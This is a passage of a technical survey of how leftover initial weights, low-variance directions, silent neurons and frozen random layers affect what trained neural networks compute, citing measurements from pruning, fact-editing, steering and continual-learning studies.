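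Yu and Wu then replaced layers with smaller ones that kept only the strongest output directions. They used 2,000 unlabeled images to choose the directions and fine-tune the smaller network. This removed a third of DeiT-B's parameters and lowered its accuracy by 0.23 percentage points. Fine-tuning could have repaired some of the damage, so the small loss does not show that the removed parts had no effect.

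Ashkboos and colleagues tested deletion without fine-tuning in language models. They rotated the residual stream onto its principal directions, which differed from block to block, and deleted the weakest. In their main experiments, they removed a fixed 10% to 30% of the dimensions rather than setting a variance threshold. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. In OPT 66B, perplexity rose from 9.33 to 9.43 with 10% removed and to 9.85 with 30% removed. In Llama-2 7B, it rose from 5.47 to 5.89 with 10% removed and to 8.12 with 30% removed. Deleting inert directions would not have changed perplexity, so the weakest tenth of the stream still carries information that these models use.

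The variance along a direction is also an imperfect guide to its importance. Ashkboos and colleagues discarded a fixed share of the variance at each layer, which removed more directions from some layers than from others. With about 25% of directions removed overall, this improved perplexity in all four OPT models they tested but worsened it in all three Llama-2 models. PCA minimizes the error in reconstructing the activations (*IrekoGPT*, 2026), but even a small reconstruction error can greatly affect a later layer.

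The choice of sample text also matters. The original Llama-2 7B averaged 69.0% on five standard tests. After losing 30% of its dimensions, it averaged 51.5% when the sample came from Wikipedia and 57.9% when it came from a collection of instructions and answers. Some directions that are faint in Wikipedia text are evidently useful elsewhere.

The most detailed measurements come from Wang, Ge and colleagues, who collected 10 million activation vectors of each type from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Their main measure, effective rank, needs no cut-off. It divides the singular values of the centred activations by their sum, which gives proportions pₖ, and computes

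exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ).

The result equals the full dimension if all singular values are equal, and 1 if only one is nonzero. For the activations in the 1,000-dimensional example, it is about 570. The table also shows two measures that do use cut-offs.

| Share of dimensions | Attention outputs | Feedforward outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | About 60% | About 90% | About 90% |
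| Singular value above 1% of the largest | 74.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Needed to recover 99% of the loss | 39.1% | 95.3% | 96.9% |

For the last row, Wang and colleagues replaced the activations with zeros and restored the strongest directions until the model had regained 99% of its lost performance. They also found lower effective rank in the attention outputs of GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3. Later layers read the residual stream, whose effective rank is close to full in all three rows, so the lower rank of attention outputs does not imply that those layers have many idle weights.

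Wang, Ge and colleagues trace much of the narrowing to the attention output matrix, which shrinks some directions far more than others. Random weights can cause part of this effect. If the heads filled their dimensions evenly and the output matrix were a square random matrix, the effective rank would be only about 80%, because such a matrix has many small singular values. The measured 60% is well below that, so either the heads' outputs are uneven or training changed the matrix, or both.

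Attention output matrices look unusually random. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) compared the input directions of weight matrices with the principal directions of the activations entering them. In one middle block of Pythia 410M and one of Llama 3.1 8B, the query, key and value matrices' input directions with the largest singular values closely matched principal activation directions. The attention output matrices had no notable matches. In Pythia, a match appeared within the first 1,000 training steps and later faded. A matrix without a match still affects its input, since even a random matrix responds to every direction it receives.

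### Editing weights in nearly empty directions

Null-space methods deliberately use directions in which a layer's inputs have little or no component. If the columns of X are the inputs to a layer with weights W, and a weight change Δ satisfies ΔX = 0, then (W + Δ)X = WX, so the layer's outputs on those inputs don't change. This is useful in continual learning, where a network learns several tasks in turn and tends to forget the earlier ones.

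*Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduces a method of this kind called Adam-NSCL. It averages xxᵀ over a layer's past inputs, finds the eigenvectors of the resulting matrix with the smallest eigenvalues, and projects each update onto the space they span. The projection comes after Adam's rescaling, so the rescaling cannot push the update back into the occupied directions.

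Wang, Li and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect eigenvalues of exactly zero, so their method treats a direction as empty if its eigenvalue is at most a chosen multiple of the smallest one. In a ResNet-18 image classifier, they set the multiple to 50, and the directions that qualified accounted for less than 5% of the sum of the eigenvalues in every layer. Because the cut-off is relative to the smallest eigenvalue, some directions always count as empty, even in a layer whose inputs fill the space evenly.

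*Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) finds the directions that inputs do occupy and blocks updates along them. *Flattening Sharpness for Dynamic Gradient Projection Memory Benefits Continual Learning* (2021) gives the rule for choosing these directions, which is to keep the strongest ones until together they account for at least a chosen share ε of the inputs' squared Frobenius norm. *LibContinual* (2025) notes that both methods limit how much the network can still learn, because they confine updates to a smaller space.

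*Memory-Free Continual Learning with Null Space Adaptation for Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a recent variant that chooses directions from the weights and so requires no stored data. It trains only in the directions where a weight matrix has small singular values. But small weights in a direction don't imply small inputs in that direction, or the reverse. In the two-by-two example, the inputs all lay on the line through (1, 1), yet the random draw had left large weights along (1, −1). Conversely, a weight change in a direction where W is small alters the output whenever an input has a component in that direction.

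*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses the input-based method to edit individual facts in language models. It treats the second matrix of a feedforward block as a memory in which a vector of hidden activations, called the key, retrieves a stored fact. Fang and colleagues collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and compute the eigenvectors of the sum of the keys' outer products. Because eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, they treat directions with eigenvalues of at most 0.01 as empty, and confine every edit to those directions. The cut-off is a fixed number, so which directions count as empty depends on the scale of the activations and the number of keys.

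The edits work well but have side effects. After 2,000 edits, Llama 3 8B gave the new fact a higher probability than the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% for an earlier method, MEMIT. Its score on related facts that should have stayed the same fell from 89.5% to 67.9%, although MEMIT did worse, at 51.6%. The mathematical guarantee covers only the sampled keys, and it holds exactly only if the remaining eigenvalues are zero.

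Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed most of these results and extended the test to 10,000 edits. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits and degraded after about 5,000. The benefits were also uneven on newer models. They point out that AlphaEdit computes its empty directions once, from a fixed sample, so its guarantee provides little assurance for other inputs.

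AlphaEdit's success is evidence that inputs can produce activations in these directions. Let P be the projection onto the supposedly empty directions. An edit ΔP changes the output for a new fact with key k by ΔPk, which is zero if k has no component in those directions. Editing therefore works only because the keys of new facts have components in directions where the keys of the 100,000 sampled facts had almost none.

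### Possible inputs that training never included

Leftover initial weights can affect a layer's output when an input has a component in a direction that was absent from training. Gradient descent with weight decay leaves only the shrunken initial weights in such directions. If x₂ is the part of the input perpendicular to the span of the training inputs, the layer's response to x₂ is C·W₀x₂, where W₀ is the initial random matrix and C is the fraction of it that remains after weight decay. For a square matrix with the usual initial scale, W₀x₂ is about as long as x₂. If C is 19%, as in the earlier example of a run with a cosine schedule, the response to x₂ is about a fifth as long as x₂.

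Image classifiers are the clearest case, because every array of pixel values is a permitted input even if the training images occupy only a subspace. Melamed and colleagues show how to use the leftover weights to change such a classifier's answer. Their network has m hidden neurons, and ℓ of its d input dimensions are unused in the training data. To change a positive classification, they add up the leftover weights of the neurons that push the output toward the negative class, subtract those of the neurons that push it toward the positive class, and move the image in the resulting direction.

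This works because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. The squared length of each neuron's leftover weights is about ℓ/d, while their dot products with the leftover weights of all the other neurons add up to only about √(ℓm)/d. When ℓ is much larger than m, each neuron responds mainly to its own contribution to the step. Active neurons that push the output toward the negative class become more active, and those that push it toward the positive class do not. The same direction works for many images, and reversing it works for images in the negative class.

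The theorem requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)log(m²d). With 3,072 input dimensions, half of them empty, the network can have at most five hidden neurons. The result is therefore more useful for explaining a mechanism than for explaining the weaknesses of practical classifiers. Melamed and colleagues also show that the network becomes more robust with smaller initial weights or a large enough penalty on squared weights.

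In a language model, the embedding rows of tokens that never appear in training are an exact example of weights that training leaves untouched. Missing directions are probably much rarer deeper in the network. On ordinary text, no singular value of the residual stream in Llama-3.1-8B's middle layer was below 1% of the largest, and pretraining text is far more varied than this sample. Directions with little activation are more likely to matter there than directions with none. Nobody appears to have measured how much of a language model's response to strange prompts comes from its initial random weights.

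### Steered activations that match no prompt

Researchers can also put a language model into states that no prompt produces. In activation steering, they add a fixed vector to the residual stream at every token position to change the model's behaviour. They often compute this vector as the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, with probability one over the random initial weights, no prompt reproduces the steered activations exactly.

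The proof relies on prompts being countable. A vocabulary is finite, so one can list all possible prompts, even without a limit on their length. Each prompt gives one activation vector per position at a chosen layer, so the reachable activations can also be listed. Such a list of points takes up no volume in activation space. If the steering vector is drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the steered activation is almost surely not one of those points.

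Real steering vectors depend on the same weights as the activations, so they are not independent random draws. Mishra and colleagues therefore take one pair of prompts and consider the squared distance between the steered activation of one and the natural activation of the other. With activation functions such as GELU, this distance is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. The proof rules out the first case by constructing, for any pair, weights that make the distance nonzero. With random weights, each pair therefore has zero probability of matching, and because there are only countably many pairs, the probability of a match with any prompt is also zero. To extend this from random to trained weights, they rely on an earlier result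 by Nikolaou and colleagues about what gradient descent preserves.

A steering vector equal to the exact difference between two prompts' activations can still make those activations match at one position. Mishra and colleagues prove that the activations then almost surely differ at the next position.

The steering vector is a difference between averages of reachable activations, so it lies in their span, and the weights that act on it also act on ordinary prompts. The theorem therefore does not imply that any weights are inert. It also holds regardless of the vector's length. Adding a vector a billionth as long would move activations out of the reachable set just as surely, with no noticeable effect on the model.

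The proof also assumes exact real numbers, whereas computers store activations with limited precision. A stream of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible states. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more 3,900-token prompts than that, so some prompts must share a state, and the argument from countability no longer applies. Mishra and colleagues do not settle this case theoretically, but their experimental findings held in a model whose weights they had rounded to 4 bits.

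In practice, it matters more whether some prompt produces activations close to the steered ones, because nearby activations usually have similar effects. Mishra and colleagues leave this open too, and it can't be settled by counting prompts. Fewer than 10⁵⁵⁰⁰ points are enough to come within a tenth of the radius of every point in a 4,096-dimensional ball, and there are more possible 1,100-token prompts than that. But whether the activations from real prompts are spread that evenly is an empirical question.

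Mishra and colleagues' experiments on three small chat models suggest that prompts whose activations closely match steered ones are at least hard to find. A token-by-token search recovered the original prompts from natural activations but failed at the first token for every steered example. The natural activations nearest to the steered ones mostly came from the original, unsteered prompt. The search considered only prompts of the same length. In a separate test on one of the models, they put up to 64 examples of the steered behaviour before the prompt. As the number of examples grew, the activations moved further from the steered ones, even when the model's behaviour became more similar.

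## Neurons that never fire

If a neuron outputs zero on every permitted input, the weights that carry its output to the next layer have no effect. Training can produce such neurons in a ReLU network, and training then stops updating their weights.

### How a ReLU neuron dies

A neuron in a feedforward block has a row w of incoming weights, a bias b and a column u of outgoing weights. For an input x, it computes s = w·x + b and h = ReLU(s), and adds hu to the block's output. If δ is the error vector at that output, backpropagation gives these gradients:

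- for u, hδ
- for w, (u·δ)·ReLU′(s)·x
- for b, (u·δ)·ReLU′(s)

The slope ReLU′(s) is 1 when s is positive and 0 when s is negative. When s is negative, h is also 0, so all three gradients are 0. If s is negative for every training example, w, b and u receive no gradient, and gradient descent, Adam and Muon leave them unchanged apart from weight decay.

One oversized update can cause this. Suppose a neuron has a single input that ranges from 0 to 1 in the training data, a weight of 1 and a bias of 0. If an update lowers the bias to −1.5, s lies between −1.5 and −0.5 for every training example, and the neuron stops firing permanently.

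Weight decay cannot revive a neuron if it shrinks w and b by the same factor, because s then moves towards zero without changing sign. Some developers exempt biases from decay. In that case s approaches b as w shrinks, so the neuron revives only if b is positive.

The neuron in the example would still fire at an input of 2, so whether it counts as dead depends on the inputs considered. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) calls a neuron dead if it goes silent on the whole training set and stays silent. *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020) requires it to be silent on the whole input domain. Most measurements of language models use a sample of text, a much weaker test than either.

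### Networks that are dead before training

A neuron can also be dead from the start. ReLU outputs are never negative, so a neuron that receives only ReLU outputs cannot fire if its weights and bias are all negative. If the initial weights and biases are equally likely to be positive or negative, about one in 2,000 neurons with 10 inputs starts out dead, and essentially none with several hundred inputs do.

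Lu, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Dying ReLU and Initialization*, study the worst case, in which the whole network outputs a constant. For L layers of width N, they prove that the probability of this at initialization is at most

1 − (1 − 2⁻ᴺ)ᴸ⁻¹.

Any given signal entering a layer has an even chance of activating each of the N neurons, so it activates none of them with probability 2⁻ᴺ. The signal has to pass through L − 1 such layers, so the probability that it activates no neurons in at least one of them is at most 1 − (1 − 2⁻ᴺ)ᴸ⁻¹. For 10 layers, this bound is 70% at width 3, 25% at width 5 and 0.9% at width 10. Simulations gave about 60%, more than 10% and less than 1%, respectively.

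Lu and colleagues also prove that no gradient-based method can fix such a network, since training can only move the network's constant output to the best-fitting value. They reduce the risk with an initialization that makes one randomly chosen weight or bias of each neuron positive. They add that modern networks are wide enough for the problem to be rare. Residual connections also protect transformers by carrying the signal past a dead layer. Dead neurons in a language model therefore almost certainly died during training.

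### Silent neurons in language models

The best-known measurement is in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, where Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) counted the neurons that never fired in OPT, a family of ReLU models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They ran the models on more than 20 million tokens of encyclopedia articles, code, mathematics, legal and medical text, and online discussions.

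In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of the neurons were silent on all of this text. Larger models generally had more silent neurons. Nearly all the silent neurons were in the first half of the network.

Voita and colleagues leave open whether these neurons can never fire or respond only to patterns too rare to occur in their sample. If a neuron fires at random on a fixed fraction of tokens, the fact that it never fired in 20 million tokens suggests that the fraction is below about one in 7 million. A neuron at that limit would still fire about 15,000 times in 100 billion tokens of training text.

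Other findings in the same study make it plausible that seemingly dead neurons respond to rare patterns. The largest model has 5,351 neurons that each detect just a few tokens, usually variants of one word, and these are also concentrated in the early layers. Such a neuron would look dead if its tokens were missing from the sample. Some other neurons fire only at the first few positions of a text, so they would also look dead in a sample cut from the middle of documents.

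Most of a model's activations can be zero even if it has no dead neurons. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that 92.7% of the feedforward activations in Nemotron-H-8B, which uses squared ReLU, are zero. This could happen if every neuron fired on about 7% of tokens.

### When activations are small rather than zero

Most recent language models use GELU or SiLU, where SiLU(s) = s·σ(s) and σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Both functions approach zero as s becomes more negative, but their slope is almost never exactly zero, so the neuron still gets some gradient. At s = −5, the slope is about −0.03 for SiLU and −0.000007 for GELU. Adam can turn even a tiny gradient into a step of normal size, unless the gradient is small compared with the constant Adam adds to its divisor.

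Calling such a neuron dead requires a threshold. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, count a GELU or SiLU neuron as dead if its activation stays between −0.1 and 0.1 across five datasets, which include reading questions, film reviews and online comments. For a ReLU neuron, the activation must stay at exactly zero. The table shows their results for models at 16-bit precision.

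| Model | Activation | First block | Middle block | Last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | ReLU | 23.35% | 0.24% | 0.14% |
| Phi-2 | GELU | 21.51% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| Llama-2-7B | SiLU, gated | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Mistral-7B | SiLU, gated | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5 3B and 7B | SiLU, gated | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Part of the difference between Phi-2 and the SiLU models may come from the threshold. GELU stays within 0.1 of zero once s is below about −1.5, but SiLU does so only once s is below about −3.5. A neuron whose s always lay between −3 and −2 would therefore count as dead with GELU but not with SiLU.

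In a gated block, a small activation can also have a large effect, because the block multiplies it by a second linear function of the input. *Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) examines neurons whose gate is closed, meaning that the input to SiLU or GELU is zero or negative. Feedforward blocks tend to cancel part of what the previous layer added to the residual stream. In ten gated models, closed gates accounted for 71% to 140% of this cancellation. The share can exceed 100% because open gates may have the opposite effect. Setting the closed gates' values to zero in a single block raised the cosine similarity between the two layers' contributions from −0.18 to −0.03 in one case and from −0.22 to 0.03 in another. Rounding small negative activations to zero would therefore discard part of what these models compute.

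Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Aurora*, use a stricter definition that also depends on gradients. They count a neuron as dead if its average activation is below 5% of the layer's median and Muon would give its incoming weights less than 1% of the average squared update. They chose these thresholds to fit their own training runs.

By this definition, about 5,630 (1.1%) of the 524,288 feedforward neurons in Rnj-1, an 8.3-billion-parameter model with GELU gates, are dead, and most of these are in the first ten layers. In Laguna-XS.2, 28.6% of the 8,192 neurons in the first feedforward layer are dead. In both models, at least 99.8% of the neurons that were dead on web text were also dead on the other datasets tested, which included mathematics and code.

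This consistency makes it unlikely that the neurons specialize in one kind of text. They could still fire on very rare inputs, because the definition relies on averages. A neuron that fires on one token in 10 million, at 100 times the typical size, has a root-mean-square activation of about 3% of the typical value. Dewulf and colleagues call their survey of published models preliminary.

They attribute the dead neurons to how Muon updates matrices with more neurons than inputs. Muon makes the columns of the update perpendicular and equally long, but the rows, one per neuron, can have very different lengths. A neuron with a small gradient gets a small update, so it keeps contributing little and receiving small gradients. Adam's rescaling would counteract this. Making all rows of the update equally long eliminated the dead neurons in their training runs. If the explanation is right, the incoming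 weights of the dead neurons in Rnj-1 and Laguna-XS.2 should be mostly left over from initialization.

### Dormant neurons and resets

Silent neurons are a bigger practical problem in reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards and its training targets depend partly on its own changing estimates. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) scores each neuron by dividing its average absolute activation by the average for its layer. A neuron is τ-dormant if its score is at most τ, so a 0-dormant neuron is silent on every input in the sample.

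When Sokar and colleagues trained DQN, a standard agent, on Atari games, the share of dormant neurons rose steadily. To find the cause, they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10. Dormancy fell during training when the labels were fixed, but jumped each time the researchers shuffled them. Dormancy also rose in agents that learned from a fixed set of recorded games, but fell when these agents had fixed random targets. Changing targets therefore seem to matter more than changing inputs. Language model pretraining uses fixed targets, so this cause should have little effect there.

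Dormant neurons mostly stayed dormant, and removing them did not affect the agents' scores. However, a network with many dormant neurons was worse than a freshly initialized one at learning to imitate a stronger agent.

Sokar and colleagues' remedy, ReDo, regularly gives dormant neurons new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero. If the dormancy threshold τ is 0, this leaves the network's output unchanged. Because a reset neuron's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights get no gradient on the first step and start to learn only after the outgoing weights have changed.

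Across 17 Atari games, DQN agents that used ReDo to reset dormant neurons outscored those trained with weight decay or with periodic resets of a whole layer. ReDo also prevented the collapse in performance that usually occurs when DQN makes many updates per game step. Resetting random neurons or the most active ones made performance collapse, so the benefit depends on choosing neurons that do little. Later work looks for better criteria for choosing which neurons to reset. *Stagnant Neuron* (2026) finds that, in games with several agents, an alternative measure identifies lost learning ability better than dormancy does. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) describes a method that selects neurons by the size of their gradients.

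The evidence for resets in language models is weaker. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained models with ReLU gates and a penalty on the size of activations, which reduces the computation needed to run them. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, only 29 of 5,632 neurons per layer fired on an average token. More than 30% of neurons were silent throughout a training step of about a million tokens, and most of these went silent within about the first 1,000 steps.

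After every training step, Cetin and colleagues moved the gate weights of each dead neuron a tenth of the way towards fresh random values. This almost eliminated dead neurons. Average accuracy on seven tests rose from 46.2% to 46.6%, but the loss changed by no more than 0.001, so the gain may be due to chance. A third of the neurons were evidently unnecessary at this scale.

Resets also make initialization residue harder to identify. After 50 consecutive resets of this kind, only about 0.5% of a neuron's old gate weights remains, and the rest consists of random numbers drawn during training. These numbers look like initialization residue but do not match the initial checkpoint, and weight decay has had less time to shrink them.

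### Proving that a neuron is dead

Layer normalization sometimes makes it possible to prove that a neuron is silent on every input. It gives the block's input x a length of at most √d, where d is the width of the residual stream, if one ignores the learned gains and offsets. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths, so

s = w·x + b ≤ ‖w‖√d + b.

If the bias b is below −‖w‖√d, s is negative for every prompt, so a ReLU neuron is dead. For d = 768, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model, and ‖w‖ = 0.5, the bias has to be below −0.5 × 27.7, or about −13.9.

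Multiplying each entry of w by its gain and adding w·β to the bias accounts for the gains α and offsets β. If the normalization subtracts the mean, one can also subtract the mean of the rescaled w's entries from each entry, which shortens the vector and makes the test easier to pass.

The test is very strict. If inputs point in all directions equally often, w·x has a standard deviation of about 0.5 in this example, so a bias of −13.9 is nearly 28 standard deviations below zero. With a bias of −3, the neuron would fire on only about one token in a billion, but it would still fail the test by a wide margin because any input whose cosine similarity with w exceeds 0.22 would activate it.

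Nobody appears to have published a count of neurons that pass. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compare biases by their rank within each layer, so their results can't be checked against the absolute value of −13.9. Their results do show that a strongly negative bias is weak evidence that a neuron never fires. They looked for neurons that respond to the same inputs in five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. These neurons typically have large weights and unusually negative biases, and they fire rarely but in response to identifiable features, such as a particular letter or a medical context.

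Weight decay can eventually make a silent ReLU neuron pass the test if the bias is exempt from decay. With b = −3, ‖w‖ has to fall from 0.5 to below 0.108, about 22% of its original length. In the earlier example with a cosine schedule, decay leaves 19% of the original length, so a neuron that died at the start of the run would be provably dead by the end. If decay shrinks w and b by the same factor, the neuron gets no closer to passing.

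GPT-2 uses GELU, which is not exactly zero for negative inputs, but the same bound can show that a neuron's activation is negligible. If s is always below −5, the activation is smaller than 0.0000015 in magnitude. In the example, this requires a bias below −18.9. Many recent models, including Llama, have no biases in their feedforward blocks and use RMSNorm, which has no offsets. The bound can never show that a neuron in these models is negligible, because an input pointing along w would make s positive. A proof for such a model has to show that the earlier layers cannot produce that input.

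### Dead neurons in the weight matrix, and how fine-tuning revives them

A dead neuron occupies one row of the block's input matrix and one column of its output matrix, and their values alone don't establish that the neuron is dead. If it died in the first few training steps, both are close to their random initial values. If it died late, the row may still match a recognizable pattern and the column may still promote sensible next tokens, so the neuron can look like a working detector. Weight decay shrinks both, so a row with a small norm suggests that the neuron is dead, but the weights of a neuron that died recently won't have had time to shrink.

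Removing a dead neuron safely requires deleting its bias b as well as its input weights w. If b is positive and the neuron never fires only because w·x is always below −b, deleting w alone would make it fire on every input.

Whether a dead neuron can recover depends on the layers below it. Shin and Karniadakis (2019), in *Trainability of ReLU networks and Data-dependent Initialization*, call a neuron tentatively dead if some change in its inputs could activate it, and permanently dead if none could. In a simple network, first-layer neurons receive the data directly, so any that are dead on the whole input domain never recover. Deeper neurons can recover when training changes the layers below them. In a transformer, even the first feedforward block receives vectors that depend on trainable embeddings, attention weights and normalization gains, so training can change the inputs of every feedforward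 neuron.

Fine-tuning can therefore revive a neuron without changing its weights. In the example with a weight of 1 and a bias of −1.5, the neuron's input ranged from 0 to 1. If fine-tuning doubles the output of the layer below, s reaches 0.5 and the neuron fires. New text can also revive a neuron if it contains a pattern that the earlier training data lacked. Even a neuron that passes the bound can revive, because the bound depends on the normalization gains. These gains still receive gradient through other neurons, and if they grow enough, the bound no longer holds.

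When a silent neuron fires, it adds its old outgoing column to the residual stream. That column may hold random numbers or a pattern that was useful earlier in training. The neuron also starts to receive gradient again, so fine-tuning can train it to do something useful or stop it from firing.

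## Random weights that do useful work

When leftover random weights act on activations the network can produce, they change the input to later layers, and training adapts those layers to the change. Researchers test how much random weights can contribute by freezing most of a network's weights at their initial values and training only the rest.

### A random layer with a trained readout

In the simplest design, the first layer applies random weights and a nonlinear function to the input and never changes. Training adjusts only the second layer, the readout, which computes a weighted sum of the first layer's outputs. Rahimi and Recht (2007), in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, design the random layer to approximate a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. One example is the Gaussian kernel,

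k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2).

This kernel equals the average of cos(ω·(x − y)) over random vectors ω whose entries are independent standard Gaussian numbers. Rahimi and Recht's method draws D such vectors and computes 2D features:

z(x) = (cos ω₁·x, …, cos ω_D·x, sin ω₁·x, …, sin ω_D·x)/√D.

Since cos a cos b + sin a sin b = cos(a − b), the dot product z(x)·z(y) is the average of cos(ωᵢ·(x − y)) over the D draws. For large D this average is close to k(x, y), so a linear readout of z(x) can approximate kernel regression.

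The accuracy improves with the width D. For a given pair of inputs, the probability of an error of at least ε is at most 2exp(−Dε²/2). With ε = 0.1, this bound is 1.3% for D = 1,000 and 0.009% for D = 2,000. To keep the error below ε for all pairs in a bounded region at once, D has to grow roughly in proportion to the input dimension divided by ε².

The distribution of the random weights matters too. On a census dataset, Rahimi and Recht got an error of 14.9% with 500 random features, compared with 15.1% for an exact kernel method. On a dataset of forest types, 5,000 random features gave an error of 11.6%, far worse than the exact method's 2.2%. Another kind of random feature, which records the cell of a random grid that an input falls into, also gave 2.2%.

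Their follow-up, *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* (2008), covers any bounded feature function φ(x; w) whose parameters w come from a distribution p. Suppose the target function is

f(x) = ∫ α(w)φ(x; w) dw, with |α(w)| ≤ M·p(w) for some number M.

Suppose K random features w₁, …, w_K are drawn from p, and the k-th one gets the readout weight α(w_k)/(K·p(w_k)). The weighted sum averages to exactly f(x) over random draws, and the typical error for a single draw is at most M/√K, so quadrupling the width halves this bound. M is large if f relies on features that p rarely produces. In the experiments, AdaBoost, which searches for good features, needed fewer features than a random layer to reach the same accuracy.

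### Random transformers with trained embeddings

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, applied a similar idea to transformers. They froze all the attention and feedforward layers at their random initial values and trained only the token embeddings, position embeddings and output layer. Their two-layer model of width 1,024 for modular addition had about 204,000 trainable parameters and 25.2 million frozen ones. The table shows median test accuracies over ten random initializations.

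| Task | Frozen layers, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | Frozen layers, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199 | 100% | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| Finding the value that followed a marker | 100% | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Adding two ten-digit numbers | 100% | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
| Checking whether parentheses balance | 100% | 92.3% | 87.3% | 100% |

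Zhong and Andreas attribute the 92.3% to imperfect training settings, so it isn't evidence that frozen layers are better. The results at width 16 show that random layers depend more on width, as the theory of random features suggests.

Training only the output layer, which is closest to Rahimi and Recht's design, reached only 0.4% accuracy on unseen modular additions, no better than guessing, and 27.3% on ten-digit additions. The embeddings also have to be trained, so that they map inputs to directions along which the random layers already compute something useful. Zhong and Andreas call this subspace selection. In the modular addition model, ten directions accounted for 64% of the variance of the activations after the first layer, compared with 21% in the fully trained model.

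The resulting networks resemble trained ones in some ways. In the modular addition model, the embeddings formed circles, as in the networks Nanda and colleagues studied. In the marker task, the frozen attention heads behaved like induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to what came after it. So a head can have a recognizable function even if training never changed its weights.

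Random layers did much worse at tasks that require many dimensions or a lot of stored information:

- Zhong and Andreas trained models of width 128 to memorize 262,144 arbitrary associations. The fully trained model learned 80.5% of them and the one with frozen layers 4.5%. The difference in size does not explain the gap, because the fully trained model stored 2.88 bits per trainable parameter and the other only 0.41.
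- On simple children's stories, a model with frozen layers and a width of 512 reached a loss of 2.64, about the same as a fully trained model of width 32. The best fully trained models reached 1.35. The frozen model's sentences were mostly grammatical but made little sense, and adding more frozen layers did not help.
- When a frozen model of width 512 had to imitate other random transformers, its errors rose sharply as the width of the imitated model grew from 12 to 32.

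Zhong and Andreas's experiments show that a matrix with no learned structure can be essential to a learned computation, so reading each matrix separately can miss that computation entirely. The frozen matrices alone contain no information about modular addition, since they are the same before and after training. The experiments don't establish the paper's broader conclusion that attempts to understand a model by inspecting its parameter matrices, without its behaviour on natural data, "may be fundamentally limited". The embeddings are weights too, and the circles are visible in them. Multiplying the embeddings by the frozen matrices would also give task-dependent virtual weights between tokens.

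### Freezing only part of a transformer

In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) later separated the contributions of different layers by training versions of the Llama architecture with different parts frozen. The most restricted version of attention replaces the attention pattern with fixed random numbers, so each position mixes information from the others in the same way regardless of the text.

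| Frozen at random values | Retrieval accuracy | Associations memorized | Loss on Wikipedia text | Loss on educational web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 2.78 | 3.05 |
| Query and key matrices | 97% | 69% | 3.07 | 3.16 |
| Whole attention pattern | 11% | 67% | 3.73 | 4.08 |
| Feedforward blocks | 100% | 19% | Not reported | Not reported |

The model with frozen query and key matrices can still learn where to attend. The attention score between positions i and j is proportional to (W_Q hᵢ)·(W_K hⱼ), where hᵢ and hⱼ are the vectors at those positions. With W_Q and W_K fixed, training can still change the score by changing hᵢ and hⱼ through the embeddings, value matrices and feedforward blocks. Dong and colleagues found induction heads in this model. They also proved that a single layer of attention and feedforward computation with random query and key matrices can approximate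 any continuous function whose output at each position depends only on earlier positions, as long as the inputs are bounded. When the attention pattern itself is fixed, the model cannot learn where to attend, and it fails at retrieval.

Dong and colleagues describe the language modelling results for frozen queries and keys as close to standard. Perplexity was about 12% higher on educational web text but about 34% higher on Wikipedia text. Most of the model was also still trained. In the memorization test, the query and key matrices held only about 8% of the parameters, whereas the feedforward blocks held half. The results are therefore weaker evidence of how well a language model could work if most of its weights were random.

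Transformers whose layers are all random perform worse as they get deeper. When Dong and colleagues trained only the embeddings and output layer on ten-digit addition, accuracy fell from 100% with two layers to 24% with eight. Each random layer makes the vectors at different positions more alike, so later layers are less able to tell them apart. A model with a fixed attention pattern scaled to prevent this still reached 100% with 16 layers, but its feedforward blocks were trainable.

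Pretrained weights also make better frozen layers than random ones. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) uses six frozen layers of Google's language model Gemma 4 31B on new tasks and compares them with six frozen random layers of the same width. The random layers allowed some learning on copying and addition but did worse than the pretrained ones. On a third task, based on a cellular automaton, the training loss with random layers stayed at the level of guessing for 50,000 steps.

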